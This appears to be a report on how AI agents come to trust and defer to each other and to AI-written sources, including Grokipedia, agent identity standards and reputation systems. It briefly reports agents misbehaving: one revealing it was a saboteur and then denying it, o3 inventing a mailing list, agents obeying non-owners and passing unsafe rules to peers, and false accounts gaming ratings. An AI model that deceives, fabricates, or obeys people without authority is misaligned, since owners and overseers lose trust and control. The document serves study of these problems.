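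Agents could also give up a correct belief when a colleague contradicted it. In a game where some agents had to secretly sabotage a shared project, Sonnet 4.5 revealed in the public chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said it. Kozobarich reports that Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped messages, but others began to doubt the messages. The agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information.

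### What memory carried forward

The way Village agents store memories helps explain why some claims lasted. According to Kozobarich, an agent decides after 40 actions what to add to its memory file, and replaces the file with a summary when it gets too long. The next session begins with that summary in the prompt. Conclusions tend to survive summarizing better than the reasoning behind them or doubts about them. If each summary had an 80% chance of keeping a caveat, only about a third of caveats would survive five summaries.

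The source of a claim can disappear in the same way. "o3 says there is a list of 93 people" might become "we have a list of 93 people" in an agent's notes, and the agent reading them later can't tell whether it saw the list or only heard about it. It may then believe the claim because it trusts its own notes, even if it no longer trusts o3.

Memory can also preserve an accusation after the evidence has changed. In the sabotage game, the group voted out an agent called Claude Code after a technical failure. The next day an administrator confirmed that the failure was real, but the agents let the vote stand. One of them recorded that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

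However, a written record does not automatically influence later agents. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) describes TerraLingua, a simulated world that does not reset between tasks. Its agents have limited resources and finite lifespans, but they can leave written artefacts that outlast them. According to Kozobarich, these artefacts made information more stable only when other agents read, changed and recombined them. The imaginary mailing list had this kind of influence because four agents kept acting on it, whereas the Village's neglected onboarding guides did not.

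### Whom did agents with persistent storage obey?

A persistent agent usually has an owner who is entitled to give it instructions. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents respect the owner's authority. In February 2026, they ran six agents on OpenClaw, the framework that many Moltbook agents use. Each agent had a name, memory files and access to email and chat. Over two weeks, twenty researchers gave the agents ordinary requests and tried to make them misbehave.

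The agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, including requests that did not benefit the owner. They refused mainly when a request looked suspicious. For example, one refused to forge an email's sender, and another dismissed messages that merely claimed special privileges. They seem to have considered whether a request looked harmful more than whether the person had the right to make it. The owner's authority was recorded, but in practice the agents extended much of it to almost anyone who could contact them.

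The agents sometimes used each other's advice more carefully. An agent named Doug told another, Mira, how to download research papers. When Doug's first method failed on Mira's machine, Mira reported the problem and asked what else Doug had tried. One of the alternatives worked. Mira relied on Doug's experience but tested each suggestion, and so used the advice without deferring much to Doug.

In another case, Doug and Mira both correctly rejected a suspicious message, and Mira treated their agreement as a second safeguard. But both had confirmed their owner's identity through the same account, so if that account had been compromised, both would have been wrong. Agents could spread bad practices as well as good ones, and one gave another an unsafe set of rules without being asked.

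Shapira and colleagues wanted to find out which failures were possible, so their cases don't provide failure rates. Their set-up also went against OpenClaw's security advice, which says its agents are not meant for several users. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents often asked for detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to act independently.

### The separate effect of memory and a stable name

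None of these studies isolates the effect of persistence. The agents in the Village and in *Agents of Chaos* had stable names and memories throughout, and neither study had a comparison group without them. The laptop and game experiments varied the authority the prompts gave one agent, but not how long the agents had known each other.

After the Village agents had trained their leader, Tekofsky informally compared their choice with the views of separate instances of some of the same models. The separate instances recommended empowering a team and argued against micromanagement, whereas the Village agents had chosen a leader that mostly delegated tasks. Dozens of hours of shared history may have changed what the Village agents wanted, but Tekofsky acknowledges that a single run cannot settle this. The tasks also differed, since the separate instances were describing a good leader in general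 while the Village agents had to build one that worked. The comparison concerns which leader agents prefer, not whether they defer to one they know.

Other experiments address parts of the question. The negotiating agents carried trust scores from one game to the next, but the scores alone did not significantly help them agree. Source names affected what models selected, but the models knew those names from training, not from working together.

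*Emergence World* (2026) describes a platform that could support a more direct test. Each agent stores a record of events, a diary of reflections and a separate file on its relationships, including how much it trusts each of the others. Researchers could delete the relationship file while keeping the record of events, or keep both and give a familiar agent a new name.

Such a test would have to treat the source's memory and its followers' memories separately. If o3 had left the Village an hour after making up the mailing list, the other agents might still have spent four days looking for it, because their own notes mentioned it.

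## When do AI systems rely on reference works written by other AI systems?

Agents in the AI Village picked up false claims from colleagues they talked to every day. An AI system can also depend on another system it has never exchanged a message with, by consulting a reference work the other system wrote. The main example is Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. xAI's language model, Grok, writes the articles. Grokipedia's name and pages persist, so other systems can return to it as they would to a persistent agent. It gives no orders, so any authority it has is informational.

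AI systems seem to use Grokipedia mainly for obscure factual questions, and they cited it less after search engines began ranking it lower.

### From a page to an answer

Grokipedia has articles on two men named Bill Adair. One was a baseball player and coach who died in 2002, and the other is a journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, the journalist reports that the article on the baseball player merges the two, so that its subject leaves baseball and wins a Pulitzer Prize (Adair, 2026). If someone asks a chatbot what the coach did after he retired, the merged article has to pass through five steps before it can affect the answer.

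The first is publication. Grok writes the article, and the site labels it "fact-checked by Grok". Readers can suggest corrections, but Grok decides whether to accept them. By February 2026, Grok was also making more than three quarters of the suggestions, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). It accepted about two thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people, so it does reject some changes. But a model that mixed up two people while writing an article may well mix them up again while checking it.

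Even this review stopped for five months. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, found 13,002 suggestions waiting for a decision in early August. They compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the text of any article. The SpaceX article still did not mention that the company had sold shares to the public in June. Updates resumed in late September.

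Next, a search engine indexes the page, storing a copy and ranking it for display in search results. Links from other sites can raise the page's rank, but they don't verify its content. The chatbot then sends a query to the search engine to retrieve pages. Retrieval selects pages for relevance, and the merged article is highly relevant to a question about Bill Adair.

The chatbot's software puts passages from some of the retrieved pages into the model's context, the text the model reads before it answers. The company running the chatbot can filter out pages at this step. Gizmodo's *LLM Brainrot Is Here* reports that OpenAI told The Guardian it applies safety filters against links associated with "high-severity harms". Such a filter would probably let through a page that confuses two men with the same name.

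Finally, the model writes an answer and may cite the page, paraphrase it or ignore it. If the context also includes an accurate biography, the model may detect that the two conflict. For an obscure person, the Grokipedia page may be the only detailed source in the context.

### What does Grokipedia cite?

Adair found 32 errors in the 5,600-word Grokipedia article about himself, and none in his 700-word Wikipedia article. Length alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because at Grokipedia's rate a 700-word article would have about four errors. But this is one biography, and checking thousands of articles this way would take experts on every subject. Most researchers have studied Grokipedia's references instead.

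In *Epistemic Substitution*, Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026) compared 1,000 Grokipedia articles with the Wikipedia articles on the same topics. They collected nearly 600,000 citations in September 2026 and had a language model sort them into eight types.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per 1,000 words | 34.0 | 21.8 |
| Share of citations to news and journalism | 43.5% | 30.9% |
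| Share of citations to academic sources | About 27% | About 10% |

User-generated content, such as forum comments and personal blogs, had a share 4.9 times as large in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia. The share for charities and think tanks was 2.7 times as large. Grokipedia added references at a steady rate of about 21 per 1,000 words, while Wikipedia's rate varied much more between articles. One possible reason is that Wikipedia's editors add references where somebody has challenged a claim, but the study did not test this.

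These categories describe a source's type, not its quality. A government blog post can be more accurate than a journal article. *Epistemic Substitution* also doesn't check whether each source supports the sentence that cites it.

*What did Elon change?* (2025) comes closer to measuring quality by using the ratings that Wikipedia's editors give to sources. It found that 5.5% of Grokipedia articles cited at least one source that Wikipedia blacklists, nine times the share of Wikipedia articles that did. Among Grokipedia articles without the licence required for text copied from Wikipedia, the figure was 11.7%, compared with 0.9% for the matching Wikipedia articles. Grokipedia's weaker sourcing therefore seems to come mostly from what Grok wrote itself. However, Musk said he created Grokipedia because Wikipedia is biased, so he would presumably reject its editors' ratings as a standard.

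Mehdizadeh and colleagues chose their articles from Wikipedia's most frequently edited pages, such as those on Switzerland and George Washington. AI systems have many other sources on these subjects, so they are more likely to depend on Grokipedia for obscure ones. Grokipedia's articles on obscure subjects could have better or worse references than the articles in this sample.

### How often do AI systems cite Grokipedia?

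When The Guardian asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 more than a dozen questions, the model cited Grokipedia nine times. Some of these citations supported claims about links between Iran's government and the telecommunications company MTN-Irancell, and about the historian Richard Evans, according to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*. GPT-5.2 did not cite Grokipedia on topics where the site was already known for misleading information. Because The Guardian chose the questions, the test shows that GPT-5.2 sometimes cites Grokipedia, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

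Marketing-analytics firms have counted citations on a much larger scale. Ahrefs told The Verge in early 2026 that Grokipedia appeared in more than 263,000 ChatGPT responses to 13.6 million prompts, or 1.9%, according to an extract in beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn't the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk's Grokipedia*. English Wikipedia appeared in 2.9 million responses, or 21%. But another firm, Profound, estimated that Grokipedia received only 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations, according to Storyboard18.

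The figures differ partly because Ahrefs counted responses and Profound counted citations. If every response cited ten sources, a website that appeared once in 1.9% of responses would receive 0.19% of all citations, which is still about 10 to 19 times Profound's estimate. The difference in units could explain the whole gap only if the average response cited roughly 100 to 190 sources, which is implausible.

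The rest probably comes from the samples. Ahrefs says its tracking tool uses a large set of real user queries backed by search data. These may include more requests for encyclopedic facts than ordinary ChatGPT conversations do. Profound's estimate is based on billions of citations, but a large sample can still contain an unusual mix of questions. Both firms also sell services to companies that want AI systems to mention them, so they benefit if customers believe AI citations matter.

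In March 2026, *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026) reported newer Ahrefs figures of about 356,000 AI citations for Grokipedia and 24.9 million for Wikipedia. These figures cover several AI systems, so the increase from 263,000 does not show that ChatGPT was citing Grokipedia more often. Wikipedia had 70 times as many AI citations as Grokipedia but an estimated 1,615 times as many visits from search engines. Relative to search visits, AI systems cited Grokipedia about 23 times as often as Wikipedia.

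### What happened when Google ranked it lower?

Google began ranking Grokipedia lower in late January or early February 2026. The analytics firm Peec AI found that ChatGPT and two of Google's AI search products cited Grokipedia less at the same time. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility* (2026) reported further losses in April, and an August update reported that the drops were continuing.

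Peec AI attributes the decline to search rankings, because AI systems find pages through search engines and a page that falls in the rankings is less likely to reach the model. This is plausible, particularly for Google's own products. However, the reports in The Guardian and The Verge appeared at about the time the decline began, and AI companies could have responded by restricting Grokipedia directly. The timing is consistent with both explanations. Edits to the articles cannot explain losses between late April and August, because the articles weren't changing then.

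*The Rise and Fall of Grokipedia*, by the marketing firm Stan Ventures, makes a stronger claim, reporting a correlation of about 0.97 between Grokipedia's search traffic and its citations in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above the search results. But two series that both rise for a few months and then fall will be closely correlated even if neither affects the other. The report also says that ChatGPT's citations of Grokipedia fell to zero by 28 February, but that series had levelled off at only about 26 mentions a day. At that rate, the total from the first citation in November to the end of February would be under 3,000, so this count must differ greatly from the one that produced 263,000 responses. Zero mentions in such a small count doesn't show that ChatGPT had stopped citing Grokipedia.

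### Do retrieval systems prefer machine-written text?

Grokipedia might have an advantage simply because a language model wrote it. Many retrieval systems use a neural network *E* to turn a question *q* and a passage *d* into vectors, and then score how well they match, often with

$$s(q,d) = E(q)\cdot E(d)$$

Researchers can test whether a retrieval system scores machine-written text higher by having a language model rewrite a human-written passage without changing its meaning, then comparing the system's scores for the two versions. Cocktail, for example, adds machine-written counterparts to BEIR, a standard collection of retrieval tests. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reviews several studies in which retrieval systems scored the machine-written versions higher, an effect known as source bias.

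Earlier research offered several explanations. Many retrieval systems build on language models, so they may represent machine-written text in a way that favours it. They may also favour predictable text. Perplexity measures how predictable a passage of *n* words is to a language model:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

If the model gave every word a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Language models tend to produce likely words, so their own writing usually has low perplexity.

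*Relevance Supervision* instead looks at how retrieval systems learn from questions and passages labelled as relevant or irrelevant. If the relevant passages also differ in style, a system can learn to judge relevance by style, and machine-written text may happen to have the favoured style. Song and colleagues' agents acquired a source preference in a similar way, so balancing the training data might reduce this bias too.

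As with named sources, a preference between passages with the same meaning may be too weak to matter when one passage is better. Grokipedia dropped in Google's rankings even though it was still machine-written, so any advantage from its style was too small to prevent the drop.

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) audits AI search engines' answers on subjects such as politics, health and the environment, using a detector called Pangram to look for AI-generated pages among the sources they cite. A detector can help establish whether AI wrote a page, but not whether the page is accurate.

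### Does the cited page determine the answer?

A system can cite a page that had no effect on its answer. The model may have learned the fact in training, or another page in its context may have contained the same information. This is particularly likely with Grokipedia because many of its articles resemble Wikipedia's. The news site Indicator found that over half of Grokipedia's articles largely emulated Wikipedia at launch.

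The position of a citation is only slightly better evidence. Jim Yu, chief executive of the analytics firm BrightEdge, told The Verge that ChatGPT often lists Grokipedia among its first sources, whereas AI Overviews usually show it alongside several others. He concluded that ChatGPT gives it much more authority, but a link could come first only because it supports the first sentence of the answer.

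A page can also affect an answer that doesn't cite it. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that some ChatGPT answers appeared to draw on Grokipedia without listing it. Citation counts would miss these answers, as well as anything a model had learned from Grokipedia during training.

Researchers could test reliance directly by asking a chatbot the same question with the page in its context, without the page, and with one fact on the page changed. If they can't edit the context, they could look for distinctive errors. A chatbot that answers that the baseball coach founded PolitiFact has probably relied on the merged article or on something derived from it. Researchers could also use the months when Grokipedia wasn't updated. If a chatbot cited Grokipedia in July and correctly reported that SpaceX had gone public, that information must have come from another source.

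### How a claim can end up supporting itself

Suppose Grokipedia takes a claim from a forum post. A chatbot repeats the claim, someone publishes the chatbot's answer on a blog, and two other websites copy the blog. Another AI system now finds the claim on four pages.

Like the copied package list, the extra pages add no evidence. If forum posts of this kind are right 70% of the time, the claim is still 70% likely to be true. A system that counted the four pages as independent would put the probability at about 97%.

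The citation becomes circular if Grok later finds the blog and adds it to the Grokipedia article as a reference. The article then appears better supported, even though nobody has checked the original claim. Taha Yasseri, a researcher who has compared the two encyclopedias, warns in comments published by Trinity College Dublin that citing sources like Grokipedia can reinforce existing errors.

Each step in this process is plausible. Grokipedia cites user-generated content, chatbots have cited Grokipedia, and Peec AI says that Grok uses Google Search, which could lead it to the blog. But to find out how often a claim goes through every step, researchers would have to follow individual claims from page to page.

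Agreement between Grokipedia and Wikipedia can be misleading for the same reason if Grok copied the sentence from Wikipedia. An AI system could avoid double counting by tracing each claim to its origin, but Grokipedia's edit log makes this difficult. DiResta and Robertson found that after a mass rewrite in March 2026, the log began to show many accepted edits as rejected. For the article on the actress Prunella Scales, it now lists nine of ten edits from launch week as rejected, although the article appears to include them.

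## How can agents verify one another's identity and reputation?

An AI system that reads a Grokipedia article at least knows which website it came from, but a message from another agent may carry only a name. Suppose an installer gets a message under the name of the package list's maintainer, telling it to install version 2.1 and delete an old folder. The installer needs to know whether the sender is the agent that has maintained the list, whether that agent may order deletions on this machine, and whether it is usually right about versions.

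An agent's identity, permissions and reliability are separate questions. The real maintainer may have no right to delete anything. An agent with every permission may still give wrong advice about Windows. An impostor may happen to give good advice.

### Signatures and certificates

Many agents identify themselves by sending a secret, such as an API key, with each request. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that such a key does not prove identity, because anyone who obtains it can use it. In Moltbook's first days, outsiders could obtain agents' keys and post as those agents. People also share their own passwords with their agents, and a service may then be unable to tell an agent from its owner.

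With a digital signature, like those that agents on OpenAI's message board used, the sender never shares its private key. The maintainer signs each message with that key, and the installer checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed even one character of the message.

The installer still has to get the right public key. If an impostor can pass off its own key as the maintainer's, all of the impostor's signatures will be valid. The agents on the message board never solved this. One solution is a certificate, in which an organisation the installer already trusts signs a statement that the key belongs to the maintainer. Another is a registry, a shared list where anyone can look up which key or address belongs to which name. Either way, the installer has to trust whoever issues the certificates or controls the entries.

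Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration*, propose giving every agent a certificate and having it sign records of its prompts, tool use and results. They acknowledge that signatures cannot guarantee the records are true, but a signature would show which agent was responsible for a false record.

### Agent cards and registries

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, lets agents from different companies find one another and exchange work. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, says more than 150 organisations support it. Each agent has an agent card, a file at a fixed address on its website. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the required fields include a name, a description, a version, a list of skills and the addresses where the agent accepts messages. None of them records past results,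 so a developer can list "package advice" as a skill without evidence that the agent has ever given a correct answer.

Signing the card is optional. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a software vendor's guide, says that clients should verify any signature they find, but also need a policy on whose signatures to accept. The software project Bernstein documents a scheme in which a client downloads the card and then the public keys from the same server. This would reveal whether somebody had altered the card in a directory, but whoever takes over the server can replace both the card and the keys. *Card signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, describes a client that also checks cards it gets from a registry or a saved copy.

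ERC-8004, a standard that launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, creates registries that no single company runs. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three of them. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a token that shows who owns it, and links to a file describing the agent and its services. The reputation registry stores ratings from clients. The validation registry is meant to hold independent checks of agents' work, but Xiong and colleagues found no live version on the three blockchains they studied through May 2026.

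### What survives a change behind the name?

A valid signature shows that the sender controls a key, but not which model wrote the message. If a developer replaces the maintainer's model or rewrites its prompt, the key, the card's address and the registry number can all stay the same, and every identity check will still succeed.

The owner of an ERC-8004 identity can also transfer it, and the new owner can link it to a different file. A transfer clears the agent's payment address, but ratings are attached to the agent's ID number, so the new owner would apparently inherit the previous owner's reputation. The blockchain records the transfer, so a careful client could check for one.

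Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes a stricter, short-lived identity that depends on a signature of the agent's current code and model. Other systems would check it before every critical operation, so they would notice a new model. But if a new identity also meant a new record, the maintainer would lose its history with each update. Its beta estimate would fall from 0.896, based on 180 successes and 20 failures, to 0.5.

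A better arrangement might keep the long-lived name and store the model version with every rating, so that others could decide how much the old ratings should count. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) similarly argues that an identity should link an agent's operator, its model or software version, its permitted tasks and evidence of its past behaviour.

An agent can behave differently even when its code and model stay the same, because its memory can change. For example, agents in the AI Village searched for an imaginary mailing list because of what was in their notes.

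### What is an agent permitted to do?

An agent can prove it has permission to do something by presenting a token, a credential that allows particular actions for a limited time. NIST recommends short-lived tokens with narrow permissions. It also points to efforts to develop standards that would reduce those permissions as agents delegate tasks to one another.

However, the permissions that a system lists can differ from what it is able to do. *AuthorityLens* therefore starts from outcomes. Its researchers drew up 599 of them, such as deleting a file outside the working folder or reading a file of credentials. For each outcome, they identified the smallest groups of participants that could bring it about, where a participant is a person or a model with its own permissions. They then calculated three measures:

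- System Authority is the share of the 599 outcomes that the system can bring about at all.
- Authority Separation is the average number of participants that must act together, counting only the outcomes that are possible.
- Principal Authority is how much one participant can do. It scores 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if it needs one other participant, 1/3 if it needs two, and 0 if it cannot contribute. The measure is the average over all 599 outcomes.

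When OpenAI's Codex is set to ask the user for approval, the assistant can cause 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user. Its Principal Authority is therefore (318 + 279/2)/599, or 0.764. The table compares some of the 13 configurations of Codex and two other coding tools, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI.

| Configuration | Possible outcomes | Authority Separation | Assistant's Principal Authority |
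|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask for approval | 597 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 1.857 | 0.527 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with Model Review | 552 | 2.837 | 0.338 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 1.013 | 0.916 |

OpenCode's Plan and Build modes allow exactly the same outcomes. Plan mode stops the main agent from editing files in the ordinary way, but the agent can still edit them through the command line or delegate the work to another agent that can edit them. Gemini's Plan mode removes the command line, which leaves only 76 possible outcomes.

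Gemini's Model Review adds a second model that must approve nearly every action, but it doesn't change what the system can do.

These measures count the participants but don't assess how well they review one another's actions. In Codex's mode where a model approves actions instead of the user, Authority Separation is also 1.467. If the reviewing model tends to make the same mistakes as the assistant, its approval adds little protection. A human reviewer may not add much either. Gemini's Default mode requires the user's confirmation for 473 of its 552 possible outcomes, and NIST warns that people who get too many requests start to click "allow" without thinking.

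An agent usually can't see how an unfamiliar agent's system is configured, so it couldn't calculate these measures itself and would have to rely on the operator or an auditor to publish them.

### Weighting ratings by the rater's standing

An installer that has never used the package list could ask other agents how reliable the list is, but would then have to decide whose ratings to believe. EigenTrust, an algorithm that Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, gives more weight to raters who are highly rated.

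Each agent *i* counts its good dealings with agent *j* and subtracts the bad ones to get *s<sub>ij</sub>*. The algorithm treats negative results as zero and divides by the rater's total:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(s_{ij},0)}{\sum_k \max(s_{ik},0)}$$

This normalisation gives every rater shares that add up to 1, so an agent can't gain influence by submitting more ratings. An agent's overall score is the sum of the shares it gets, weighted by the scores of the agents that give them:

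$$t_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\,t_i$$

Here is an example with three agents:

| Rater | Good minus bad dealings | Shares after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 with B, 2 with C | 0.8 to B, 0.2 to C |
| B | 3 with A, 3 with C | 0.5 to A, 0.5 to C |
| C | 40 with A | 1 to A |

The scores must satisfy

- *t<sub>A</sub>* = 0.5 *t<sub>B</sub>* + *t<sub>C</sub>*
- *t<sub>B</sub>* = 0.8 *t<sub>A</sub>*
- *t<sub>C</sub>* = 0.2 *t<sub>A</sub>* + 0.5 *t<sub>B</sub>*

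and add up to 1. The solution is about 0.417 for A, 0.333 for B and 0.250 for C. If we simply added up the ratings, A would get 43, B 8 and C 5, and C's forty dealings with A would swamp everything else.

The calculation resembles PageRank but uses the results of agents' dealings with one another instead of links, so a complaint can't raise an agent's score. But it assumes that agents that provide a good service also rate others honestly and competently. The maintainer of an excellent package list could judge other agents carelessly or lie about its rivals.

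### How false accounts defeat the score

Now two more accounts join, D and E, which belong to the same person and rate only each other. A has seven net good dealings with B, two with C and one with D, so it gives D a share of 0.1. In every round, a tenth of A's score goes to D, and none of it comes back because D and E pass their scores only to each other. Eventually D and E hold the entire score, leaving the three honest agents with none.

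EigenTrust's defence is to name some pre-trusted agents in advance and return part of the total score to them in every round:

$$t_j = (1-a)\sum_i c_{ij}\,t_i + a\,p_j$$

Here *p<sub>j</sub>* is agent *j*'s share of the pre-trusted amount and *a* is the fraction returned. If A is the only pre-trusted agent and *a* is 0.2, the scores are about 0.427 for A, 0.239 for B and 0.164 for C, and D and E have about 0.171 between them. The owner of D and E could create a thousand more accounts without raising that total, as long as A, B and C gave none of them a good rating. But in the version of PageRank used on Moltbook, every node has a small fixed score to pass on, so each new account would raise the owner's total.

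This protection makes the system less open. Somebody has to choose the pre-trusted agents, and A would keep a score of at least 0.2 even if every other agent had a bad experience with it. Other agents' ratings count only through chains that start with A, so a new agent that does excellent work for clients outside those chains scores zero. EigenTrust scores therefore depend partly on assigned authority, even though they look emergent.

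Agents can also escape a bad record by changing their name. Under the beta formula, an agent with two successes and 18 failures has an estimate of 0.14, but if it registers again it starts at 0.5. EigenTrust removes the incentive to do this because newcomers start at zero unless they are pre-trusted, but it can't distinguish an honest newcomer from an agent with a terrible record. A network could send newcomers a few low-risk jobs so they can earn ratings, though dishonest agents using new names would get some of those jobs too.

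### Ratings on ERC-8004

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the standard's launch to 13 May 2026. Their data show how a reputation system works when anyone can join and submit ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
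| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as likely false accounts | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

About 20% of registered agents had a rating, but many of these did not seem to offer anything to rate. On Base, 56% of agents had ratings but only 15% had a valid file listing a service, so at least seven in ten rated agents there had no such file at the end of the study.

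A few accounts produced much of the activity. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers submitted an average of 387 ratings each. One reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. On two of the networks, the top 1% of wallets held more than half of all agents.

Xiong and colleagues looked for false accounts by tracing where each reviewer's wallet got its first money and flagging groups whose money came from the same source. Shared funding alone doesn't prove that one person controls a group, since strangers might withdraw their first funds from the same exchange account. But the largest groups also moved from agent to agent, giving similar scores and reusing the same labels, which looks more like automation than independent reviewing. Some of these reviews could come from a legitimate service that checks whether agents are online, but they would still be one source of evidence rather than hundreds.

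Among agents rated by both flagged and other reviewers, the flagged reviewers' ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

Few ratings came with evidence that the reviewer had used the agent. At least 98.7% on each network included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but they can get around this by rating from another wallet.

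It also costs very little to change a score. With *n* ratings that average *m*, a single rating of

$$v = (n+1)\tau - nm$$

moves the average to any target τ. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but an agent with ten ratings averaging 80 could still reach 90 with ten perfect ratings, at a total cost of about three US cents on Base. The median agent needed only one more perfect rating to reach 90.

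Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median rating instead of the average, so that one extreme rating has little effect. But flagged reviewers submitted 92.6% of the ratings on Base, so they could often determine the median as well. Xiong and colleagues also recommend that every rating refer to a real payment or task, but someone with two wallets could pay themselves and lose only the transaction fee. The researchers also suggest a deposit that dishonest reviewers forfeit, which might be a better deterrent.

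ERC-8004's summary function requires clients to choose which reviewers' ratings to count, because averaging all the ratings would invite false accounts. The chosen reviewers play much the same role as pre-trusted agents in EigenTrust. An agent that already knows some honest reviewers can use the registry, but a newcomer, which needs it most, may not know any.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* cites another study that also found many registrations but little use. Xiong and colleagues did not test whether manipulated scores changed which agents clients chose, so their figures describe only the quality of the ratings.

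### NIST's work on standards

NIST has published principles for agent identity, but not yet a guide to applying them. It launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity (NIST, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). It plans to produce voluntary guidelines (NIST, *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026).

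Earlier that month, NIST (2026) had released a concept paper asking organisations how they use agents, what new problems agents bring and which standards they follow. The paper drew more than 600 responses. On 27 October, Booth and colleagues (2026) followed the concept paper with ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

Under NIST's principles, summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, which others can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a person should be involved when the stakes are high. Systems should keep a record of the agent's actions that it cannot alter. These principles cover identity and permission much more than reliability, so the package maintainer could follow all of them and still list the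 wrong version for Windows.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. It plans to demonstrate them in business and consumer settings, then publish a practice guide with example systems and lessons from its lab work.

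## What happens when a trusted source is wrong, and how can it be displaced?

When many agents follow one source, they share its mistakes. Suppose eleven agents each answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 90% of the time. If they err independently, their majority is wrong only when six or more make a mistake on the same question:

$$P(\text{majority wrong}) = \sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.1^{k}\,0.9^{11-k} \approx 0.03\%$$

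If eleven agents all copy one source that is right 90% of the time, they are all wrong together 10% of the time. That is more than 300 times as often as a majority of them would be wrong if each were independently right 90% of the time.

Copying doesn't change the agents' average accuracy, since an average of 1.1 of the eleven are wrong on each question either way, but it makes them wrong on the same questions. When the agents are independent, at least one is wrong on 69% of questions, but a majority is almost never wrong at once. When they copy, they are all correct on 90% of questions and all wrong on the other 10%. This difference matters little if each error harms one user and the harms add up, but it matters a lot if the group votes, or if fifty programs crashing on the same night do more damage than fifty crashing on different nights.

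In return, deference saves ten of the eleven tests. It can also make the group more accurate. If the eleven agents were each right only 60% of the time, their majority would be right about 75% of the time, while copying the source would make them right 90% of the time.

### The false Associated Press tweet of 2013

Automated trading systems faced the problem of a trusted source being wrong before language-model agents existed. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, and falsely reported that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* attributes the tweet to a member of the Syrian Electronic Army, which says it supports Syrian President Bashar al-Assad.

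The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 0.93% in three minutes and briefly lost $136.5 billion in value, according to Reuters' *SEC's Gallagher says agency looking into bogus AP tweet* (2013). The AP and the White House then denied the report. Share prices recovered, and most indexes ended the day higher, KQED (2013) reports. The whole episode lasted about ten minutes, according to Risk Management's *Too Fast for the Market* (2013).

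It is unclear how far programs acted on the tweet itself. Rogow (2013), in *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*, writes that a program searching for combinations of words such as "explosion" and "White House" started the selling, although regulators had not identified the firm behind it. But Gandel (2013), in *Tweet Retreat*, reports an estimate by Eric Hunsader of the market research firm Nanex that the first high-frequency traders reacted 15 seconds after the tweet. Most trading algorithms respond within milliseconds, so Hunsader thinks people made the first trades. A slow keyword program at a small firm might also fit his timing. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* notes that the speed of the event and the secrecy of the algorithms make causal claims difficult.

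In both accounts, other programs then sold because prices were falling. They did not need to assess the AP's reliability because they were following other traders, much as later agents follow earlier ones in a cascade.

Rogow reports that some traders avoided the crash because their systems looked for confirmation. The systems checked other verified sources, the locations of tweets and whether similar tweets were appearing. When nothing supported the AP's message, they stopped trading automatically.

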